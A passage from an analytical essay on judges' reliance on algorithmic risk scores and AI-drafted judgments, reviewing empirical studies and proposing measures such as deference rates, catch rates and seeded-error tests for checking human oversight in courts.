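Judges may also respond to a score at first and lose interest later. Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants with scores just above and below the cut-off for recommending diversion. These defendants are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off shows the effect of the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

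Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending did. Stevenson and Doleac think the decline in use suggests that judges did not find the tool helpful.

Part of the trouble was that the tool counts youth as a risk factor, because young people reoffend more often, whereas judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The later version of the study, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found that judges departed from the advice systematically, which suggests that they had other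 objectives.

The judges seem to have kept real control, because they gave the advice some weight without letting it displace a principle of sentencing. But their discretion also did harm. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores.

Judges used the Virginia tool less over time, which is some evidence against the theory that people come to rely on a machine as they get used to it. But the tool gave judges an opinion they didn't much want and saved them little work. A program that writes their judgments would save them hours, so they would be less likely to stop using it.

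### Overriding the algorithm well or badly

A judge who overrides an algorithm keeps control of the decision, but she may make it worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends release or detention. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a judge couldn't do badly just by being lenient. They estimated, for a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, what would have happened if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

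For 90 per cent of the judges, overriding the algorithm led to more missed court dates and new arrests than following it would have. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Across all the judges, overrides raised the rate of this misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in cases that looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing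 the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable benefit. Both groups had similar years of experience, though the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These findings seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the score, probably in part because the studies measured performance differently. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent, so the score had more opportunities to recommend it unnecessarily. Angelova and colleagues removed that kind of difference by holding the release rate fixed. The courts and algorithms also differed. Together, the studies show that a judge's freedom to disagree with a score protects defendants only if her judgment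 adds something useful to it.

Earlier laboratory work suggested the same. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen published experiments in which people recruited online predicted how defendants would behave before trial, with or without a risk score. People who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but still worse than the score alone, and they were poor at judging its accuracy. The participants were not judges and had only short written profiles of the defendants, so the field studies are now better evidence about courts.

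### From a number to a finished draft

All these studies concern predictions of how defendants will behave. Dyevre focuses on the same kind of tool and leaves AI drafting out of the review. There seems to be no experiment yet in which judges decided real cases with and without a language model's draft.

Worledge and colleagues ran the closest experiment, on default judgments, with the Los Angeles County Superior Court. Their AI assistant greatly reduced law students' errors on some requirements, but fewer errors do not prove that people are checking the AI. Suppose reviewers working alone get 20 files in 100 wrong, and an AI gets 8 wrong. If the reviewers correct one of the AI's mistakes and add none of their own, 7 files are still wrong. Errors have fallen by 65 per cent, although the reviewers missed seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

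American federal judges withdrew two AI-assisted rulings in 2025, which shows that a faulty draft can get past a judge. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

A draft is likely to influence a judge more than a score does. She can disregard a score with little extra effort, because she has to make and explain the decision anyway, but if she disregards a draft she has to write the judgment herself. If the draft in the joiner's case awards 3,200 euros and the judge would have chosen 2,900, she may decide that the difference isn't worth an afternoon's work.

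A draft can also cover material that the judge has not read. The PSA contains only a defendant's age and record, which a judge can usually find out for herself, and she can compare it with her own view of the case. But if her view of the joiner's case comes from the draft, she has no independent view to check the draft against.

In some ways, an AI's draft is easier to review than a risk score, which offers little legal reasoning to test. A draft sets out its steps, and if it cites its sources, the judge can check each step against the file. Many judges already review their clerks' drafts this way. But a clerk works at human speed, so the judge has a chance of keeping up, and she can ask what the clerk left out and why.

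Nobody has yet shown whether most judges would correct a bad draft or sign it. A court could find out by using the Dane County design and giving judges a draft in a random half of suitable cases. Experienced judges who didn't know which cases had a draft could then check the decisions against the files.

### What favours real review, and what favours routine approval

Blame seems to have a strong effect on whether judges follow advice. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges in Kentucky received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright argues that judges face less blame for a mistake when they can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. This effect is much larger than the shift in Dane County,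 but it concerns only marginal cases, where a small influence can change the outcome.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sex offenders that could lengthen the recommended sentence for those at high risk but could not shorten it for anyone. Sentences for sex offenders still fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended.

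Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. The algorithm's advice had not improved before the election, but ignoring it had become riskier for the judge. Secure tenure should therefore help judges to review AI advice honestly.

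To review AI advice properly, judges also need to find out when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) draws on research showing that people who learn the correct answer after each case get better at recognising reliable sources. Such feedback can also help them assess their own accuracy and the AI's. A court could regularly give bail judges figures on what happened to the people they released. The figures would need to cover every release, since the mid-Atlantic judges who reacted to a single shocking case made worse decisions. They would still leave out the people the judge detained. Feedback is much scarcer in civil cases. If the bookshop loses because of an omission in a draft and doesn't appeal, the judge will never hear about the mistake.

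Time is the condition with the least evidence. Vos's prediction about 1,000 decisions is plausible, but none of these studies varied how many cases a judge had to decide. Judges in Utah who quickly reviewed papers did not always agree with the recommendation they received. However, they could reject it with a click, and doing so often meant making the cautious choice of bail. A tired judge with a stack of finished judgments would find it easier to sign them than to reject them.

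One response is to separate the work of humans and machines more clearly. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that automation and human judgement were both valuable, but that showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing beyond what automating selected cases could achieve. Some legal scholars likewise want courts to give AI well-defined tasks of its own, and to decide openly whether a human or a machine should do the rest. Fact-checking is an imperfect model for adjudication, since a claim is usually true or false and a wrong answer does not make anyone lose their home. A court would also need legal authority to automate even the easy cases. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that having a human and an AI work on the same case must be better than dividing the cases between them.

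Judges also need to stay skilled enough to notice the AI's mistakes. Sales proposes keeping some parts of legal education free of AI so that people still learn to research, analyse and draft. According to Hilborne, Sales also expects that the profession may end up with fewer lawyers, some trained much more intensively so that they can supervise the machines. He suggests that judges may need the same training. This would be expensive, and nobody has tested whether it would preserve judges' skills. It would be cheaper to have every judge decide a random share of cases without AI, which would keep judges in practice and give the court unaided decisions to compare with aided ones.

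On this evidence, routine approval is most likely in undefended civil claims. Courts receive them in large numbers, the judge knows only what is in the papers, no opponent points out what the draft omits, and few losing parties appeal. A contested bail hearing is safer in these respects because the judge can question people and a defence lawyer can challenge the score. In undefended claims, an assistant that produces a finished order needing only the judge's signature would increase the risk of routine approval. One that points to the document behind each statutory requirement would reduce it, because the judge could check a short list of specific points.

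## How can human control over a decision be measured?

As the Dane County trial showed, a high rate of agreement does not prove that people are deferring to a system. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure could arise if VioGén had no influence and the officers would have agreed with it in 95 per cent of cases anyway, or if they would have agreed in only half of cases and gave way in nine out of ten disagreements.

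Telling these situations apart requires knowing what the judge would have decided alone, what the AI advised, and what the judge decided after seeing the advice. In the joiner's case, the three amounts might be 2,900, 3,200 and 3,200 euros. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also start from the person's own prediction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, because they find it hard to conceive of reliance without one.

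### Four measures

Let J be the decision the judge makes alone, A the AI's advice and F the final decision. N is the number of cases, and n(...) is the number that meet the condition in brackets.

| Measure | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of all cases in which the final decision departs from the advice | n(F ≠ A) / N |
| Deference rate | Of the cases in which the judge alone would have disagreed with the AI, the share in which the final decision follows the AI | n(J ≠ A and F = A) / n(J ≠ A) |
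| Catch rate | Share of wrong AI outputs that the judge corrects | n(A wrong and F right) / n(A wrong) |
| Residual error rate | Share of final decisions that are wrong | n(F wrong) / N |

When the decision is a sum of money, the court has to define in advance how close the judge's figure must be to the amount in the draft to count as following it. A judge who changes 3,200 euros to 3,190 has hardly departed from the draft.

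Suppose judges receive AI drafts in 1,000 small claims. Without the drafts, they would have disagreed with the AI in 150 cases. After seeing the drafts, they disagree in 50. The override rate is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent, but it does not measure how often the judges would have disagreed on their own. They followed the AI in 100 of the 150 cases where they would have disagreed, so the deference rate is 100/150, or two thirds.

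This assumes that no judge who would have agreed with the AI came to disagree after reading its draft. A judge could change her mind in this way if weak reasoning in the draft made her doubt a result she would have reached herself. If this happened in 20 cases, only 30 of the 50 final disagreements would come from the original 150, so the judges would have given way in 120 cases, a deference rate of 80 per cent. Two thirds is therefore the lowest rate these figures allow.

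A high deference rate does not prove that the judges did badly. A judge may read the draft, notice a contract clause she had overlooked, and change her mind for a good reason, as she might after hearing a good lawyer. To find out whether the judges were right to defer, the court has to count mistakes.

### Mistakes caught and mistakes added

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 drafts, or 4 per cent, are wrong and the judges correct 16 of them. The catch rate is 40 per cent. The other 24 mistakes remain, so 2.4 per cent of the final decisions are wrong, provided that nobody spoils a correct draft. If e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c the catch rate, and s the share of correct drafts that judges turn into wrong decisions, the residual error rate is:

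R = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

An assumed catch rate of 40 per cent is in line with the results of one experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40.0 per cent of the time when it came without explanations and 37.7 per cent when it came with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Needless overrides matter because most drafts are correct, so even a low rate of them affects many cases. Here the judges prevent 16 mistakes, but needlessly overriding 16 of the 960 correct drafts, or one in 60, would cancel out that benefit. If they overrode more than that, the court would make fewer mistakes by issuing the drafts unread.

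Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, note that some methods of reducing over-reliance on AI, such as designs that force people to think before accepting advice, also make them reject more good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias could reflect a choice to tolerate some human error to preserve human autonomy. But they add that overcorrection may violate the rights of people affected by the decision.

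To combine the two examples, suppose each claim either succeeds or fails. A judge deciding alone would be right in 30 of the 40 cases the AI gets wrong, and wrong in 120 of the cases it gets right, so the two would disagree in 150 cases. The table compares two hypothetical judges who each override 50 of the AI's drafts, all in cases where they would have disagreed with the AI if deciding alone.

| | Judge Adler | Judge Brandt |
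|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Deference rate | 67% | 67% |
| Wrong drafts corrected, out of 40 | 28 | 16 |
| Correct drafts spoiled, out of 960 | 22 | 34 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Residual error rate | 3.4% | 5.8% |

Working alone, each judge would make 130 mistakes, and the AI's unreviewed drafts would contain 40. With the AI's help, Adler makes 34, fewer than she or the AI would make alone. Brandt makes 58, fewer than she would make alone but more than the unreviewed drafts would contain. An inspector who saw only the override and deference rates could not tell the two judges apart.

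*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, where the human and the AI together do better than either alone. Adler achieves synergy, while Brandt detects some errors but introduces more than she corrects.

### Skill and suspicion

A judge's catch rate depends on how well she can distinguish wrong drafts from correct ones, and also on how suspicious she has to be before she overrides. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two factors. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies it to people who work with automated aids. The ability to distinguish is called sensitivity, and in the simplest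 model it is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of correct drafts overridden)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If d′ is zero, the judge cannot tell wrong drafts from correct ones. Adler's d′ is about 2.5 and Brandt's is about 1.6.

Suppose the head of the court tells Brandt to be more critical. She overrides on weaker suspicions and catches 60 per cent of the wrong drafts instead of 40, but gets no better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. Under the model, she would then spoil nearly 10 per cent of the correct drafts, or about 93. She would make 109 mistakes in total instead of 58, despite her higher catch rate.

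According to the same model, Brandt would make the fewest mistakes, about 38, by overriding only around six drafts in 1,000. When wrong drafts are rare and every mistake counts equally, a judge of modest skill does best by signing almost every draft. This is a problem if human review is meant to be a safeguard. More overrides would be justified if missing an error does more harm than a needless override, as it might when the error would send someone to prison.

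*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual figures for accuracy and agreement can hide a change in how much evidence people require. In the experiment on explanations, for example, explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people became more willing to follow advice in general, with no detectable difference between correct and wrong advice. A court that saw only the overall improvement might conclude that explanations had made its judges better at checking advice.

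### Ways to collect the evidence

An inspector could use a checklist to see, for example, whether the judge has had training and whether the system has a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments on whether people notice wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap, but an arrangement can pass one and still not work. Experiments need money and expertise, their results may not apply in another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat them when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result.

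The most direct way to find out what a judge would have decided alone is to ask her before she sees the AI's advice. For example, she reads the file in a joiner's case, enters "claim succeeds, 2,900 euros", and then opens the AI's draft. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used a procedure of this kind. One of them, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), gave people logic problems and disabled the submit button for the first 30 seconds so that they could not click straight through.

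Asking judges to record a provisional view before they see the AI's draft takes up much of the time that the draft would have saved, although the court could do this in only one in twenty cases, chosen at random. The method may change what it measures, because a judge who has written down a figure may be reluctant to abandon it. The court must also decide who may see the record. A losing party would want to know that the judge had first decided in its favour. Judges may write provisional views defensively if parties can obtain them, but without access a party may never learn that the AI's draft changed the result.

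Carnat (2025), in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, cites a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, which found that some judges make an initial decision, have a language model generate reasons for it, and then revise those reasons. This protects the judge's own view of the outcome. However, the deference rate then does not measure who decided the outcome, because the model writes reasons for whatever result the judge gives it.

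**Randomly withholding advice.** A court could apply the Dane County design to AI drafts and show the judge only a random half of them. As Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, this design works even where the law requires a human decision, since a human decides every case. It reveals averages rather than what a judge would have done in a particular case. If judges agree with 85 per cent of the hidden drafts and 95 per cent of the visible ones, the drafts changed a net 10 decisions in every 100, out of 15 in which the judges would have disagreed:

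Net deference rate = (95 − 85) / (100 − 85) = two thirds

The same calculation gives about 19 per cent for the risk score in Dane County and 10 per cent for the one in Utah. These are minimums, because any judges whom the score pushed away from its recommendation cancel out some of those who followed it.

The method needs many cases. With 500 in each group, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is almost 4 points either way, so the deference rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. The method therefore suits studies of a whole court better than studies of a single judge. Judges may also learn from the drafts they see and begin to decide the other cases the same way. The measured difference would then shrink even as the AI's influence grew.

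The ethical problem is that chance determines which procedure a party gets. This is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the drafts help, and becomes harder once the evidence favours one procedure, especially if a defendant's liberty depends on the result.

A court could run **seeded-error tests**, in which it gives judges drafts with known mistakes, such as a missing email, a wrong date or an invented precedent, and counts how many they correct. Airport security already uses a version of this method called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, it inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she found or missed them.

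Mistakes planted in live cases to test judges could end up in a real order. Even if the court revealed each one before the order took effect, it would have deliberately misled a judge about somebody's rights. Closed or simulated cases avoid this problem, but judges who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many mistakes they normally catch.

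Such a test takes judges' time and requires experts who can write believable mistakes. If a judge catches 16 of 40 mistakes, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 55 per cent. The test also needs correct drafts to measure needless overrides. At a realistic error rate of 4 per cent, a judge would have to read 1,000 drafts to meet 40 mistakes. Putting 40 mistakes in 200 drafts is more practical but will make her more suspicious. Sensitivity is then better for comparisons than the catch rate, because in theory it does not change with her level of suspicion.

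**Logs of time and files opened** are the cheapest evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier think it would usually be too expensive to re-enact a disputed decision as an experiment, and suggest experts could instead look for signs of inattention in its time stamps. They also caution that one decision will rarely prove automation bias. Logs are better evidence that review did not happen than that it did. If a judge never opened the sixty emails, she cannot have checked the summary against them unless she read them on paper, but even if she had them open for an hour, she may not have read them.

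A court president could use detailed logs against a slow or inconvenient judge. To prevent this, an independent custodian could hold the logs and release only totals, unless a party has grounds to challenge a particular decision.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI-written software, combines several of these methods. Its indicators include the catch rate on seeded faults, the share of decisions with a judgement recorded in advance, and the override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate. It treats operators as not reviewing if they never override a machine known to make mistakes. This is a sensible warning sign only over enough cases. If 4 per cent of drafts are wrong, a judge has a 29 per cent chance of receiving 30 correct ones in a row. The chance of 200 in a row is less than one in 3,000.

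### When there is no agreed right answer

The most serious objection to catch rates and residual error rates is that measuring them requires someone to know which decisions are wrong. Dyevre chose to review risk scores partly because a missed court date is a fairly clear benchmark, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion or the right amount of damages is inherently hard to measure. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that most research on reliance uses tasks with fixed answers, while the text a generative AI model writes often has no fixed answer to be checked against.

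The objection does not affect the override and deference rates, because they compare decisions with one another rather than with the correct answer. A court can therefore measure how much an AI influences decisions even if nobody can say whether that influence is good. To measure the quality of the review, the court needs a substitute for the correct answer.

One substitute is agreement among a panel. Five experienced judges could decide the joiner's case separately, without seeing the draft, and the court could treat the draft as wrong if all five reach the opposite outcome. A simple majority would be a poor standard, because five judges choosing between two outcomes always produce one, even when the question is open. If each judge were equally likely to go either way, at least four would agree in three cases out of eight, but all five in only one out of sixteen. Requiring unanimity is safer,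 though it leaves many cases unclassified.

The result also depends on who sits on the panel. Dyevre cites studies of asylum cases that found extreme variation between judges despite random assignment, so a different five judges might well disagree. Judges with the same training may also share the same blind spots, in which case their agreement would show that a decision is conventional but not necessarily correct. Checking one decision also takes five judges' time.

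For questions of degree, the panel could set a range. Suppose its members would award the joiner between 2,700 and 3,400 euros. Neither a draft that awards 3,200 nor a judge who changes it to 2,900 is wrong. But if every judge in the country receives a draft for 3,200 and signs it, the AI has chosen the amount everywhere, and only the deference rate would show this because no errors would be recorded.

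Reversals on appeal are easier to count because courts already record them, but few losing parties appeal. Suppose 24 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, 50 losing parties appeal, and the higher court reverses three decisions, all of them wrong. The reversal rate is 0.3 per cent of all decisions or 6 per cent of appeals, and neither figure is close to the true error rate of 2.4 per cent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about counting objections, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that objecting will harm them. Appeal courts also often let a defensible decision stand, so a decision upheld on appeal may not be the best one.

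Clear procedural errors are the most reliable substitute. Lawyers who disagree about whether the shelves were defective can still agree that a precedent does not exist, that the interest is miscalculated, or that the draft ignores an email from the owner. Software can find some of these errors, and they are easy to plant in a test. But they cover only part of a judge's work. She could correct every false citation and still accept a draft's poor reasons for disbelieving a witness.

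A correct result can also conceal bad reasoning. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. If the judge already thinks the joiner should win, she may overlook an invented precedent in a draft that reaches the same conclusion. None of the four measures would detect this if the court compared only outcomes, so it would have to count mistakes in the result and in the reasons separately.

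### Appropriate reliance and meaningful control

Two fields of research have tried to define good human involvement. Researchers who study appropriate reliance test whether people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. One common pair of measures covers only cases in which the person and the AI first disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person gives up a wrong first view. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person keeps a correct first view. Adler scores 98/120 (82 per cent) on the first measure and 28/30 (93 per cent) on the second. Brandt scores 86/120 (72 per cent) and 16/30 (53 per cent).

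These scores separate the two judges well, but they leave out most of the judges' cases. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision and the AI's advice agree. In the example, they agree in 850 of the 1,000 cases, including ten in which both are wrong. Evidence for courts is also limited, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

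Research on meaningful human control began in the debate over autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, apply its lessons to courts. They argue that human control over weapons should keep the use of force within the law, prevent gaps in responsibility when something goes wrong, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's rights. They also adapt a scale on which choosing among a program's suggestions gives a human more control than only being able to approve its choice, which gives more than only being able to veto it. By analogy, a judge who picks from three drafts has more control than one who approves a single draft, provided the three really differ.

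*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons. Tracing means that its behaviour leads back to a human who understood it and could influence it.

The two approaches can give opposite results for the same judge. Suppose the draft in the joiner's case is correct and the judge signs it without reading it. A simple reliance score counts this as a success because she followed correct advice. But she would have signed a wrong draft too, so the result does not depend on her reasons. Another judge might read all sixty emails and reject the same draft for a reason she can explain, but be mistaken. The score would count this as too little reliance on the AI, even though she controlled the decision.

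Good reliance on an AI can mean that the judge has no control over the decision. Guo and colleagues compare people's performance with the best result achievable by combining the human's and the AI's predictions. In the example, the AI is right in 120 of the 150 disagreements. Someone who knew only what the judge and the AI had each decided would do best to follow the AI every time, and would make 40 mistakes, compared with Brandt's 58. A court that adopted this standard would have an argument for removing Brandt from the process. Adler does better than the AI only because she notices something in the file that the two decisions do not show.

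Measures of reliance are easier to calculate, but they cannot replace the idea of control in deciding who should have authority over legal rights. Parts of that idea can also be tested. To test tracking, a court could take a closed case and add the owner's complaint to the file but not to the AI's summary. If the complaint should change the outcome but the judge's decision stays the same, the summary probably determined the result. To test tracing, someone could take away the draft and ask the judge why she awarded 3,200 euros and what would have led her to award less.

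### How a judge could satisfy the measures without deciding

A judge can meet an override target by making trivial changes, such as changing 3,200 euros to 3,100. If the court monitors her deference rate, she can enter a provisional view that she expects the AI to share, or one so vague that it is consistent with almost any draft. She could also read the AI's draft before entering her view. The recorded deference rate would then be close to zero even if the AI had decided every case.

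Seeded-error tests are harder to cheat, but people can learn which mistakes the testers tend to plant. If most are false citations, a judge can do well by checking only citations. The testers would have to keep changing the kinds of mistake and include omissions, which a judge can't find by looking for suspicious sentences in the draft.

A judge could also give every draft to a second AI system and accept its corrections. If that system is good, her catch rate will be high, her residual error rate will be low, and the logs of the court's own software may look normal. All four measures could look excellent, and the parties may even get better decisions, although no human has decided their case. Only asking the judge about her reasons, or testing her without access to other tools, would be likely to reveal this.

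*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends combining figures such as correction rates with a qualitative review of cases, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. For a court, this could mean that senior judges from other courts read a random sample of files together with the drafts, the edits and the final reasons. They could tell whether the judge had a reason for changing a drafted amount from 3,200 to 3,100 euros. But they would have to read the evidence themselves, which makes this one of the most time-consuming checks.

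Pressure to work quickly can defeat all of these measures even when nobody intends to cheat. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that people be able to override a system without harming their careers, even where managers measure output. If a court counts each judge's finished cases every month, a judge who spends an afternoon correcting a bad draft looks less productive than a colleague who signs it uncorrected.

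## How could a measurement become a binding limit?

A measurement of how many mistakes judges catch in AI drafts becomes a binding limit only if someone with authority has set in advance the lowest acceptable rate and what must happen when judges fall below it. Otherwise, a court could learn that its judges catch only 40 per cent of the mistakes and carry on as before.

### The parts of a limit

Turbék recommends that every court adopt a formal policy on permitted and prohibited uses, oversight and remedies before it uses any AI tool, and that it start with lower-risk administrative work. An enforceable limit needs more detail. The table gives an example for claims like the joiner's, with invented figures.

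| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task covered | Contested invoices of up to 5,000 euros between businesses | Staff start using the tool for evictions because it worked for invoices |
| Highest degree of involvement | AI may summarise the file and answer the judge's questions, but may not draft the reasons | Summaries gradually turn into drafts |
| Minimum standard of control | Judges catch at least 80 per cent of serious planted mistakes, and fewer than 1 per cent of final decisions contain a serious error | A signature counts as control |
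| Check | An independent custodian tests both figures every year and after each change of model | Nobody knows whether the court complies |
| Consequence of a breach | The court stops using the tool for this task and offers the affected parties a fresh decision without it | The court publishes a poor figure and changes nothing |

The standard of control has to leave the AI some influence. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court for letting judges use risk scores only if the scores do not alter their decisions. A score can improve decisions only by changing some of them. Judges must also be able to meet the standard in the time they have. In a 2025 UN report, Margaret Satterthwaite, the special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, points out that a judge who has to repeat the AI's work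 to verify it saves no time.

The people who chose the tool and set the workload should bear most of the consequences of a breach. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by a facial recognition system. The system's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A court that gives judges ninety seconds per draft could shift the blame onto them in the same way.

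Cancelling every decision made with a failed tool would usually go too far. If 2 per cent of the decisions were wrong, 98 of every 100 winners would lose a correct judgment. Offering a fresh decision on request would do less damage, but people who never answered the original claim are unlikely to ask for one. In those cases the court would have to re-examine the files itself.

### What should move the threshold

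A wrong order to pay 3,200 euros costs the bookshop money, but a wrong eviction order can leave a family without a home. The acceptable error rate should therefore be lower for evictions. It can be higher if a mistake is easy to reverse. A higher court can order the joiner to repay the bookshop with interest, provided the joiner still has the money. But a family that wins its appeal may find other tenants in the flat, and no court can reverse a month already spent in jail.

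Some questions, such as how much to deduct for two sagging shelves, have no agreed answer, and an error rate on them would mostly measure the testers' preferences. The court could instead restrict the AI's degree of involvement or cap the deference rate across many cases.

Green similarly asks how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would test trustworthiness more strictly when the stakes are higher. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm do most or all of the work, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have humans decide alone. In other cases, humans would decide by default, and the algorithm could help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

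Consent can justify giving AI a larger role, since two companies may both prefer a quick answer, but it is a weaker reason to accept more mistakes, especially if nobody has told the parties how often the system is wrong. It also matters whether the parties can object. If the bookshop's owner sees the AI's summary, she can point out that it omits her complaint. Undefended claims have no defendant taking part who could do this, so they need more careful checking, even though they look the easiest to automate.

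### Putting a price on mistakes

One way to derive an acceptable error rate is to compare what the AI saves with the harm its mistakes do. Let b be the benefit of using it in one case, including shorter waits and lower costs, and h the harm from one serious error. If x is the share of cases in which using the AI adds a serious error, the benefits outweigh the harm only if:

x < b/h

Suppose the benefit is worth 40 euros per case. If a wrong decision on an invoice does 4,000 euros of harm, the AI may add serious errors in at most 1 per cent of cases. If a wrongful eviction does 40,000 euros of harm, the limit is 0.1 per cent. If the time spent on careful checking uses up half the benefit, both limits fall by half.

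The objection is that courts should not price rights in this way. On these figures, one wrongful eviction is acceptable if it saves 40 euros in each of 1,000 other cases. The family that loses its home gets none of that money, and rights exist partly to protect people from such trade-offs. The figure of 40,000 euros is also arbitrary, and basing it on what people would pay to avoid eviction would value a rich family's home more than a poor family's.

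Some objections to a tool have nothing to do with its error rate. Green wants governments to draw "red lines" around uses that violate fundamental rights, such as police facial recognition and predictive policing, because neither greater accuracy nor better human oversight could make them acceptable. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, argues that a fair procedure also depends on a human encounter in which people feel heard. Under the formula, an eviction decided correctly without that encounter would count as a complete success.

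Courts already trade accuracy against cost when they simplify the procedure for small claims, and they make such trades whether or not they put numbers on them. Delay also does harm. The UN report notes that Brazil had more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and that many people there think using AI to speed up adjudication is worth the risks.

The formula is more useful for ruling tools out than for approving them. If an AI's mistakes cost more than it saves even in invoice cases, a court has little reason to use it. Passing the test should be enough for approval only where the parties' losses are money they can recover. Where people could lose their homes or liberty, legislators could exclude savings from the calculation and require evidence that judges don't make serious errors more often with the AI than without it.

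### How many cases would prove it

Suppose reviewers examine n independent decisions and find no serious error. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 cases with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. Verifying the limit for evictions in the example therefore takes ten times as many cases as verifying the limit for invoices. If checking one file takes an hour, checking 3,000 would take one reviewer nearly two years.

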